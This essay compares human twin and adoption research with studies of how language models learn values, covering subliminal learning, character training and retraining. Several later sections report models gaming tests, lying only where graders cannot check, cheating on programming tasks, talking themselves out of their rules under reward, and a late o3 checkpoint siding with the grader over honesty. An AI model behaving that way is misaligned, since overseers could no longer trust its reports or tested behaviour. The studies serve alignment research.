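Some traits persist when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier ones. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists the fine-tuned model had generated. They trained another fresh copy on the first student's lists, and so on for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The unmodified model never mentioned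 owls in 300 answers.

These averages come from only three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teacher's lists passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls every time. A typical chain might therefore lose the preference sooner.

No weights passed from one generation to the next in these chains, although the chains resemble family lines. Every student began as a copy of the same model, so the closest human counterpart is a row of identical twins, each teaching the next. The twins would all have the same genes and would pass traits on only by teaching.

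Kinship is also symmetric, whereas subliminal learning between two models can work much better in one direction than the other. With the direct form of teaching, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them.

Tang and colleagues also paired different stages of the same pretraining run as teacher and student, using number lists. They multiplied one figure for the teacher by another for the student and adjusted for how close the two stages were, which accounted for about 95–98% of the variation in the strength of transfer. Some stages were better teachers than students, a distinction with no counterpart in genetic relatedness.

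The copying is also less exact than genetic copying. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher whose favorite color was emerald increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The researchers compared 30 possible traits at a time, always with teachers and students from the same model. The teacher's own trait gained the most in only a quarter of cases, though that is about seven times the rate expected by chance. When another trait gained more, it was usually a similar one.

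In twin-study terms, the number lists are part of the student's upbringing, and its base model affects how much it learns from them. Emergent misalignment involves a similar interaction, but here the student's response also depends on which model wrote the data. If two developers fine-tuned different base models on the same harmless-looking lists, only the one whose model was related to the teacher might notice a change.

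## What small effects of upbringing imply about teaching values

In the experiments on language models, new training data often changed a model's behavior, sometimes drastically. The human studies give a reason to doubt that such changes last. Parents spend about eighteen years trying to raise honest and considerate children, whom they know well and correct daily. Some parents are strict, some are lenient and some are mostly absent. Yet adoptive siblings, who share a home but not genes, grow up with personalities barely more alike than those of strangers. If years of parenting have so little lasting effect, a company that spends a few weeks training a model to be honest may get a model whose honesty doesn't last.

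Because this argument can rest on studies of adoptees, the disputes over twin studies don't weaken it much. But even people who accept the human finding put limits on it. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes endorses the view that personality is mostly independent of how parents raise their children, but only within the typical range of families, which excludes flagrant abuse and neglect. The argument also leaps from the small share of variance that upbringing accounts for to the conclusion that teaching has little effect, and then from parents to developers.

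### A cause that hardly varies

In the invented personality scores used earlier, A = 40%, C = 5% and E = 55%. If the total variance is 100, the standard deviation is 10 points. If homes came to differ three times as much, with everything else unchanged, the standard deviation due to upbringing would triple, so its variance would be nine times as large, rising from 5 to 45.

| Source of difference | Variance, usual homes | Share | Variance, more varied homes | Share |
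|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes (A) | 40 | 40% | 40 | 29% |
| Shared upbringing (C) | 5 | 5% | 45 | 32% |
| Everything else (E) | 55 | 55% | 55 | 39% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 140 | 100% |

Upbringing now accounts for more of the variation than genes do, and the genetic share has fallen by more than a quarter. Yet nobody's genes have changed, and any given home affects a child exactly as it did before.

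We can judge the strength of upbringing by how far a given change in the home moves the score. A variance of 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so growing up in a home one standard deviation above average, rather than one standard deviation below, raises a child's score by about 4.5 points. That is enough to lift an average person above two thirds of the population. A developer who chooses training data from far outside the ordinary range might move a disposition much further, if the effect keeps growing in proportion.

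Range restriction is a weaker objection to the adoption studies themselves. Agencies often turn away applicants who have little money, poor mental health or unstable marriages, so adoptive homes differ less than homes in general. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors* cites an estimate that this reduces the variance in parents' socioeconomic status by 18%, but in their antisocial behavior by only 7–8%. If the invented variance of 5 were what remained after an 18% cut, the full variance would be 5 / 0.82 = 6.1, and C would rise from 5% to about 6%. So screening adoptive parents can't be hiding a large effect of ordinary differences between homes.

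Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, studied a wider contrast in Swedish families where a parent had a history of psychiatric illness, suicide or attempted suicide, or crime. In each family, one child was adopted into another home before the age of 10 while a brother or sister stayed. Among the biological couples, 42% had a record of conviction or suspicion for a violent or property crime, compared with 5% of the adoptive couples. Courts later convicted 26.1% of the adopted children of such a crime, and 34.0% of the siblings who stayed. Military psychologists also interviewed the sons at 18 and rated qualities such as emotional stability and leadership on a nine-point scale. The adopted sons scored 0.75 points higher than the brothers who stayed.

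Parents may have chosen which child to give up partly because of what the child was like. But the results were similar when Liao and colleagues looked only at firstborn children of mothers under 21, whose circumstances had probably forced the decision. A more serious limitation is that the adopted children also gained richer parents and, presumably, often better schools and neighborhoods, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from what their new parents taught them.

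The Swedish result also shows how a worthwhile effect, a fall of nearly a quarter in convictions, can look negligible in a twin study, which estimates shares of variance. Suppose half of a population grew up in each kind of home. About 30% would have convictions, and the rate for each kind of home would be about 4 percentage points from that average. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 30% is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the homes would account for 0.04² / 0.21, which is less than 1%. Twin researchers usually estimate shares of the variance in an underlying tendency rather than in the outcome itself, but the homes would account for little more than 1% of that variance too.

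### What nearly every family does

Shares of variance also don't measure the effects of what families do alike. Nearly all parents in a small Japanese town speak Japanese to their children, so differences between homes explain almost nothing about which language the children speak. Yet those children would have spoken Portuguese if they had grown up in Lisbon. Most families also teach children to take turns and not to hit or steal. If every family taught these rules equally well, a twin study would give C = 0 for obeying them, whether the teaching was essential or useless.

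Behavioral genetic studies measure the effect of upbringing by comparing families, so they can miss the effect of values that nearly all parents teach. Parents support different parties, but hardly any try to raise dishonest or unkind children. Upbringing leaves a clearer mark on political loyalties than on kindness, and this may be partly because families disagree more about politics, not only because children learn political loyalties more easily.

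Studies of models have the same limitation. Chang and colleagues gave all the models in their main experiment the same refusal training, so it accounted for none of the variance between them, although the models would presumably have refused far less often without it. To measure the effect of something that nearly everyone receives, researchers have to find cases without it.

### Children who went without a family

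Under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania kept many young children in institutions with too little food, extremely poor hygiene and hardly any individual care. After his regime fell, British families adopted some of them. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed 165 children adopted from Romania and 52 adopted within Britain, and last assessed them at ages 22 to 25. The Romanian children were between two weeks and 43 months old when they arrived. How long each had spent in an institution depended largely on when the regime fell, which makes it less likely that the healthiest children got out first.

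| | Adopted within Britain | Under 6 months in an institution | Over 6 months in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed as young adults | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| Few or no school qualifications | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Used mental health services at ages 15–23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |

Children who had spent under six months in an institution mostly resembled the British adoptees in their symptoms. Those who had stayed longer had lasting difficulties with attention, more autistic symptoms, and a tendency to be too friendly with strangers and miss social boundaries. Many of the long-stay children had an IQ below 80 at age 6, but by adulthood this was no more common among them than among the British adoptees. Emotional problems were no more common among them than among the British adoptees at age 6, but three to four times as common by their mid-twenties. A fifth of the long-stay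 group had none of these problems at any age.

The evidence about moral conduct is thinner. Parents rated the long-stay group higher on dishonesty, fighting and defiance in young adulthood, but the group's ratings of themselves did not show this difference. The parents may have seen behavior their children didn't admit, or they may have rated them higher because they expected trouble. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues also could not separate the effects of the length of deprivation from those of the age at which it occurred, or the effects of too little affection from those of too little food.

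*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes a second project in Romania as the first randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. The project began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 22 months on average. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would stay in the institutions and which would join foster families the researchers had found and trained. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

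The foster children did better. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that their performance on cognitive tests had improved by age four, but that they still scored below the comparison children. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, which covers a trait closer to character, reports that at 16 the children randomly assigned to foster care were less irritable than those assigned to an institution. The true effect of having a family is probably larger than this comparison suggests, because the researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution later. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12 many of the children assigned to an institution were living in some kind of family. Children in the trial had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives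 in institutions.

Differences between the adoptive families of the Romanian children in Britain have predicted little about how the children turned out. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is probably because nearly all the families functioned well. A researcher who compared only these families would conclude that a child's surroundings hardly matter, and would have to reverse that conclusion after taking the institutions into account.

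These projects show that early surroundings can have lasting effects, but they don't show that teaching works. Taking away food, affection and stimulation can damage a child, just as training on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful. That doesn't mean adding more or better lessons to an ordinary upbringing would make a child more honest. Risk also jumped somewhere between six and twelve months in an institution, rather than rising steadily. If most effects of upbringing have thresholds like this, ordinary families may all be on the same side of them, and improving an already decent home would achieve little.

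### When parents treat siblings differently

C also doesn't include every effect parents have. If a father is patient with one daughter and harsh with the other, and this makes them different, the effect counts toward E. Plomin quotes Loehlin and Nichols's conclusion that the environment accounts for at least half of the variance in personality, but that it is an environment "for which twin pairs are correlated close to zero".

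How much of the variance parenting could explain depends on how similarly parents treat their children. Let P be the share of variance that comes from parental treatment, and r the correlation between the treatment of two siblings. If the same treatment affects every child equally and does not depend on the child's genes, then r × P counts toward the shared environment (C) and (1 − r) × P toward the nonshared environment (E). Plomin has elsewhere summarized estimates of r, which are about 0.70 from parents' own reports, 0.25 from children's reports and 0.20 from outside observers' ratings. With C at 5%, parenting would account for about 7% of the variance if the parents' reports are accurate, and 25% if the observers' ratings are.

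Byrnes thinks this changes little. Nearly all parents want all their children to avoid addiction, depression and prison. A mother who is good at helping one child avoid these should usually be better than average at helping a sibling, even if each child needs something different. A drunk, neglectful father will probably fail both. Good and bad parenting should therefore make siblings more alike.

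He also doubts that low correlations between siblings' treatment reveal much about the parents. Suppose parents let any child who sits quietly in the evening watch television, and send any child who jumps on the sofa to their room. They apply this rule consistently, but one child watches television every night and the other is sent to their room every night. An observer would record very different treatment, caused by the children's own behavior. If that behavior reflected their genes, any effect of the punishment would count toward A. Similarly, a correlation between harsh treatment and later aggression is hard to interpret even in identical twins, because chance differences in development may have made one twin more difficult to begin with.

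The other side can reply that one style of parenting may have opposite effects on different children. A father who pushes his children to socialize might help a confident son and overwhelm an anxious one. He would influence both sons without making them more alike. This is possible, but it fits poorly with researchers' failure to find experiences that explain much of the difference between siblings. Parents may well change their children in ways that nobody can predict, but such effects would give them little help in raising an honest child.

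Knowing that a lesson's effect depends on the learner could be more useful to a developer than to a parent. If the same lesson improves one model and harms another, the developer can try it on a copy, test the result and discard the copy if the lesson fails. Parents can't copy a child or undo a lesson that fails.

### What developers control that parents don't

Byrnes explains parents' weak influence by comparing two sources of reward. A boy may enjoy defiant thoughts while his parents praise him for obedience. The enjoyment accompanies each defiant thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. His parents praise him a few times a day, often at the wrong moment, because they can't see what he is thinking and may not have noticed an offense he just committed. He may not even like being praised. Byrnes concludes that children learn whatever suits their own inborn rewards when their parents are around,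 which is different from learning what their parents want.

Evolution may also have made children hard to mold. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in the 1970s that the genetic interests of parents and children only partly overlap. A girl who believed everything her parents told her might give up more for her brothers and sisters than is in her own genetic interest. Neural networks have no such evolutionary history, so there is no reason to expect this kind of resistance in them.

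Some of the other limits don't apply to developers either. In reinforcement learning, they write the reward or choose who gives it, and the training program uses it to change the weights directly, so training doesn't depend on the model enjoying the reward. They can repeat a lesson as often as their budget allows. Byrnes also matches rewards with genes rather than parenting, so weak effects of parenting are little evidence of how well developers can shape a model.

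But developers give many rewards, and these can conflict. A company might use a few thousand examples to train a model to be honest, then reward it millions of times for writing programs that pass their tests. If the model can pass by altering the tests, the second reward, much like the boy's enjoyment of defiance, frequently and precisely reinforces the wrong habit. Unlike parents, the company controls both rewards, but it has to notice the conflict before it can correct it.

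Developers also can't directly reward good motives. They can record every number inside a network while it answers, which no parent can do with a child's brain, but they can't yet reliably infer its motives from those numbers. So they mostly reward what the model writes or does. A model that refuses a harmful request to avoid harm gets the same reward as one that refuses because the request looks like a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but rewarding reasoning that looks virtuous may only teach them to write that way.

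A young woman who moves to another city may gradually unlearn what her parents taught her. A released model, by contrast, usually has fixed weights, so ordinary use doesn't wear its training away, though further training can. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make some models harmful in general, although their developers had already trained them to be helpful assistants. The original developer can refuse to fine-tune a model this way, but can't control what people do with weights they have downloaded. A model that kept learning from its users after release would be much more like the young woman, because ordinary use could then wear away its training.

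### Obedience under supervision

The pessimist can accept nearly all of this and still see a warning in the human evidence. Parents do affect how children behave at home, but much of that effect later fades. Byrnes notes that people can act very differently with their families than with their friends. A change of company may therefore be enough to change behavior without any new learning, and a teacher who sees only good behavior may have taught only how to behave in front of the teacher.

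Rewards can produce this result even when the grader is strict. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the grader can detect lies on 90 of them. An honest answer scores 0, an undetected lie scores 1 because it pleases the grader, and a detected lie scores −1. A model that always lies scores 10 − 90 = −80, and one that never lies scores 0. A model that lies only on the ten questions the grader can't check scores 10. If the model can tell which questions those are, training will favor lying only on them. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because this model is never caught. The developer has to improve the checking or prevent the model from predicting when it will be checked.

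A milder problem can arise even when a model has no incentive to deceive. In one of the subliminal learning experiments, a model's preference for wolves nearly disappeared without the system prompt used in training. Training had tied the preference to a few words of context, and it could tie honesty to context in the same way.

The small effects of upbringing give developers a reason not to trust good behavior they have seen only during training. They don't show how likely a trained value is to fail to last, because the human figures describe small differences between ordinary homes and can't be converted into a failure rate for training methods that no family uses. Parents may wait twenty years to learn whether obedience has become character, but a developer can check much sooner by putting copies of the model in unfamiliar situations where dishonesty would benefit it. The result means little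 if the model can tell that it is still being watched.

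## Training chosen values into language models

Several research teams have varied the training meant to give a model good values and then measured how the model behaves. Most report the average difference in behavior between one kind of training and another. Only a few also give any idea of the share of variance in behavior that the training accounts for.

### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, from technical work on deceptive systems to films about murderous computers. A model that later acts as an AI assistant might imitate this material. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The first corpus was ordinary text. The second was filtered to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two were ordinary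 text plus about 1% AI-written documents about high-stakes situations, with AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

Each model then chose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in 4,174 situations. In one, it could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to preserve its own. The added documents described situations similar to 2,671 of these, so a model could have done well on them by recalling the documents. The other situations had no matching documents.

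| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The examples of good behavior helped almost as much on questions without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. The effect persisted after post-training, which was the same for all four models and included about 150,000 safety examples. With a system prompt instructing it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time on questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, training on these documents did not make models resistant to emergent misalignment.

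These are average shifts, and each comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The reported margins of error cover different wordings of the questions but not different seeds. If a new seed typically moves these rates by 3.4 points, as it did for refusals in the study of 150 models, the fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to be luck, but the rise from 45% to 51% could easily be. In fact, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one.

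Under the same assumption, if equal numbers of models were trained on each of the four corpora, the choice of corpus would account for roughly 96% of the variance in the first column of figures. If developers used only the ordinary corpus and the one with added bad behavior, it would account for roughly 44%.

### The last text before post-training

Tice and colleagues also found that examples of good behavior worked nearly as well when they came only at the very end of base-model training. After post-training, the model trained this way made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were spread throughout the corpus.

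Text used late in training can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with about a billion weights and trained each copy on a different final 500 million tokens. Two copies got web text, one got mathematics, one got educational text, and one got writing about norms, including published guidelines for AI behavior. The last got safety text, which described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

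The researchers then trained all six on the same examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusals, skills and instruction following. The researchers next trained them on the same pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for helpfulness rather than safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had ended on safety text. When the further training was reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

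The difference therefore showed only after further training, much as phenylketonuria does no harm until a child eats an ordinary diet. Surprisingly, the writing about norms gave no consistent protection. Perhaps a model learns more from worked examples of harmful requests than from discussions of how it should behave. The safety text also had to come last, because most of its benefit disappeared when web text followed it.

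These results are again average shifts. The experiment's three seeds varied only the later training, so they don't show how much the results depend on chance in the final stretch of pretraining. But Lu and colleagues found the same contrast in a second model, Pythia-1B, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A bigger problem is that the protection shrank from about nine points to half a point when the researchers added the same amount of final text to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The original model had been trained on only 49 billion tokens when the copies separated, so the final text was about 1% as long as everything before it. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment about harm.

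### From a written constitution to a character

Developers also write down the character they want and train a model to have it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic previously used a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Fortune (2026) reports that the company now explains its reasons, because it wants models to use judgment in situations no rule anticipates.

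Anthropic uses Claude's constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude writes some of that data. Before Anthropic published the constitution, a user persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce it, although it was not in the system prompt. Askell then confirmed its role in training, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). The model had evidently learned the text, but this doesn't establish how closely its behavior follows it.

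Anthropic has not disclosed its full method, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version with three steps:

1. The researchers write a short constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as a statement that the assistant likes gentle teasing.
2. A larger "teacher" model answers many questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same questions without it. Training then raises the probability of the teacher's answers and lowers that of the student's own.
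3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on these texts, which fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

Researchers trained 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one, into small models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). To find out what had changed, they repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which it had picked. Another model then judged from the answer which trait it was. From 25,000 such choices, they could rank about 150 traits by how often the model chose them.

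The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before the training and at 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving constitution. The models are something like adoptive siblings, and their shared upbringing made them much more alike. This result measures resemblance rather than just an average shift, but it still can't be converted into C, for the same reason that the correlations between refusal patterns in the study of 150 models can't be. One would also need to know how closely models with different constitutions correlate.

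The trained character held up fairly well under pressure. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then had a classifier guess the character from the answer. The classifier was right more often than when only a system prompt had set the character. In another test, each model had to continue a conversation that its untrained version had begun in the usual assistant's voice. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 on these models, and 0.66 to 0.84 on models trained without the third step.

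As with emergent misalignment, the base model affects how well this training works. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gemma models took on a cautious character much more readily than Qwen models, though all of them could play the character when a prompt described it. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly from decisions about money to decisions about computing time, but only weakly to decisions about saving lives.

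That study also found that plain descriptions of the character helped, but further explanation didn't. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, similarly found little benefit from giving reasons. They trained models on three versions of the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, one presented them as binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from American interests. The resulting models behaved much alike. Earlier studies they cite found that explaining the values behind rules helps, so Anthropic's approach may still be right, especially if its reasons are better than these. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each version, which makes small differences hard to detect.

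### Chosen opinions and chance

None of these experiments directly compares the effect of chosen data with that of chance, though Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used American survey questions to which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another. They rewrote 100 of these questions in 25 ways each and made 11 sets of training data, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They did the same for questions whose answers differed by education or religion.

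The researchers trained three base models on this data by five methods, all of which began with examples of answers. One method used only these examples, and the other four added pairs of better and worse answers, rewards, or both in either order. The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either party's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model favors neither party.

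For a Llama model trained only on examples, the scores included these:

| Democratic answers in the training data | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.98 |

The model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, 72% of its answers in testing were Democratic. Liu and colleagues found this exaggeration in all three base models. It was weaker when training ended with rewards, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

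To measure the effect of chance, they repeated the political experiment with two more seeds. Across the 15 combinations of base model and method, the typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, so the largest variance between seeds was 0.076², or about 0.006. The scores lay about 0.35 from the neutral value of 0.5 on average, so their variance was at least 0.35², or about 0.12. Chance therefore accounts for at most about 5% of the variance within one model and method, and the chosen data for nearly all the rest.

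This share of the differences depends on the range of mixtures, which runs from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Suppose instead that developers all aimed for balance, and their mixtures differed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Near the middle of the table, each point moves the score by about 0.023. The mixture would then produce a variance of 0.023², or about 0.0005, while the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.042 for this model and method, would produce 0.0018. Restricting the range would by itself cut the mixture's share to about 23%.

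The seeds also leave out much of what could vary by chance. They changed the order of the examples, the starting LoRA weights, and the answers the model tried during reinforcement learning. The base model stayed the same, so the spread doesn't include the effects of chance in pretraining. In the study of 150 models, differences in refusal rates came more from pretraining runs than from post-training seeds.

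It is also doubtful how far the models learned opinions. They answered by option number, and when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, more Democratic training data usually made the answers less Democratic, as one would expect if the models had partly learned which numbers to choose. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the training, by a lot for most methods.

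The mixture had a smaller effect on questions that the training did not cover, which are a better test of a disposition. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.19 to 0.26 for political questions and 0.09 to 0.14 for questions that divided people by education. The researchers measured the spread between seeds only on questions that the training had covered, so the 5% figure may not hold for new questions.

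### Values under further training

Further training may remove a value that earlier training put into a model. Liu and colleagues retrained Llama models with every degree of political preference. Retraining on balanced examples brought even strongly partisan models back to a preference score of about 0.5. Retraining on balanced pairs of better and worse answers left the models close to where they had started, and combining such pairs with rewards made the old preference even harder to remove.

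A model can also retain an old preference that no longer shows in its answers. The researchers took models that had been trained to favor one party and then the other, and undid half of the weight changes from the last stage of training. Between 48% and 59% of the answers that matched the new party then switched back to the old one, while models that had favored the same party throughout barely changed. Two models that give the same answers can therefore differ in how easily they return to earlier ones. These percentages are average effects, not shares of the differences between models.

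*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very small amount of contrary data reversed a value that a model had learned. The models assigned ships to an invented trade route, where they could follow a charter of rules or choose the cheapest crew. One model first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who followed the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favor profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

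In conversation, the two versions still endorsed the charter about equally. A developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues take this as evidence that reading about values can't make up for faulty examples later. The result may depend on how artificial the task is. Nothing else in the model's training concerned these ships, so 164 clear examples may have been the best available evidence of what the task required.

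They also tested unfamiliar situations by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. A large model that had read about the charter followed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading about a rule helped, but much less than seeing examples of it, since both kinds of model fully learned the other five rules from examples alone.

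The results of the two experiments that taught values through reading seem to conflict on whether those values last. This may be because later training in the work of Tice and colleagues included no examples of AI seizing power or deceiving its developers, so it did not contradict what the models had read. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) supports this explanation. A model that had learned compassion for animals before post-training kept it when trained on computer code but lost much of it when trained to be helpful. But unrelated training can also weaken what a model has learned, since training on arithmetic made the models of Lu and colleagues refuse less often.

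### When rewards favor something else

Rewards can also work directly against a trained value. Khursheed and colleagues trained the model gpt-oss-20b to follow rules against causing harm and against gaming tests. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, while the versions with character training did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates hardly differed.

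A version whose constitution left out the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so that rule did not cause the delay. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The training had taught the models to take account of the rules, but under reward they learned to find reasons not to follow them.

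Some of the trained character persisted in situations unlike the rewarded ones. After the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on short written tasks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that trained values lasted through reinforcement learning in earlier studies because the rewards did not favor the opposite behavior. All these comparisons are average shifts in one modestly sized model.

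Rewards can weaken a value even when they never contradict it. Baines and colleagues trained another model on ship assignments where the charter and profit agreed, then tested it on cases where they conflicted. When the model learned from examples, reading about the charter raised the rate at which it followed the charter in these cases by 34 points. When it learned from rewards and answered without reasoning first, the increase was only 8 points. Versions that did reason sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

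Such training may produce a model that seeks high scores from whatever grades its answers. As long as the grader rewards honesty, this model behaves like an honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes. Two copies of the model were fine-tuned on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

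The researchers applied this test to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in the same reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve skills and included no safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on 14 sets of programming tasks, where the documents described the grader's preferences as conflicting with those of users or the company's leadership on harmless matters such as the style of quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between users and the leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little across versions, so the later models had not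 simply become more responsive to documents in general.

These figures are average effects within a single training run, and nobody knows how much they would vary with a new seed. The released o3 also had safety training, which might have reduced the effect. But the finding suggests that developers' control over rewards is a risk as well as an advantage, because a model trained on those rewards can learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards rather than what the developers wanted the grader to teach. The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest.
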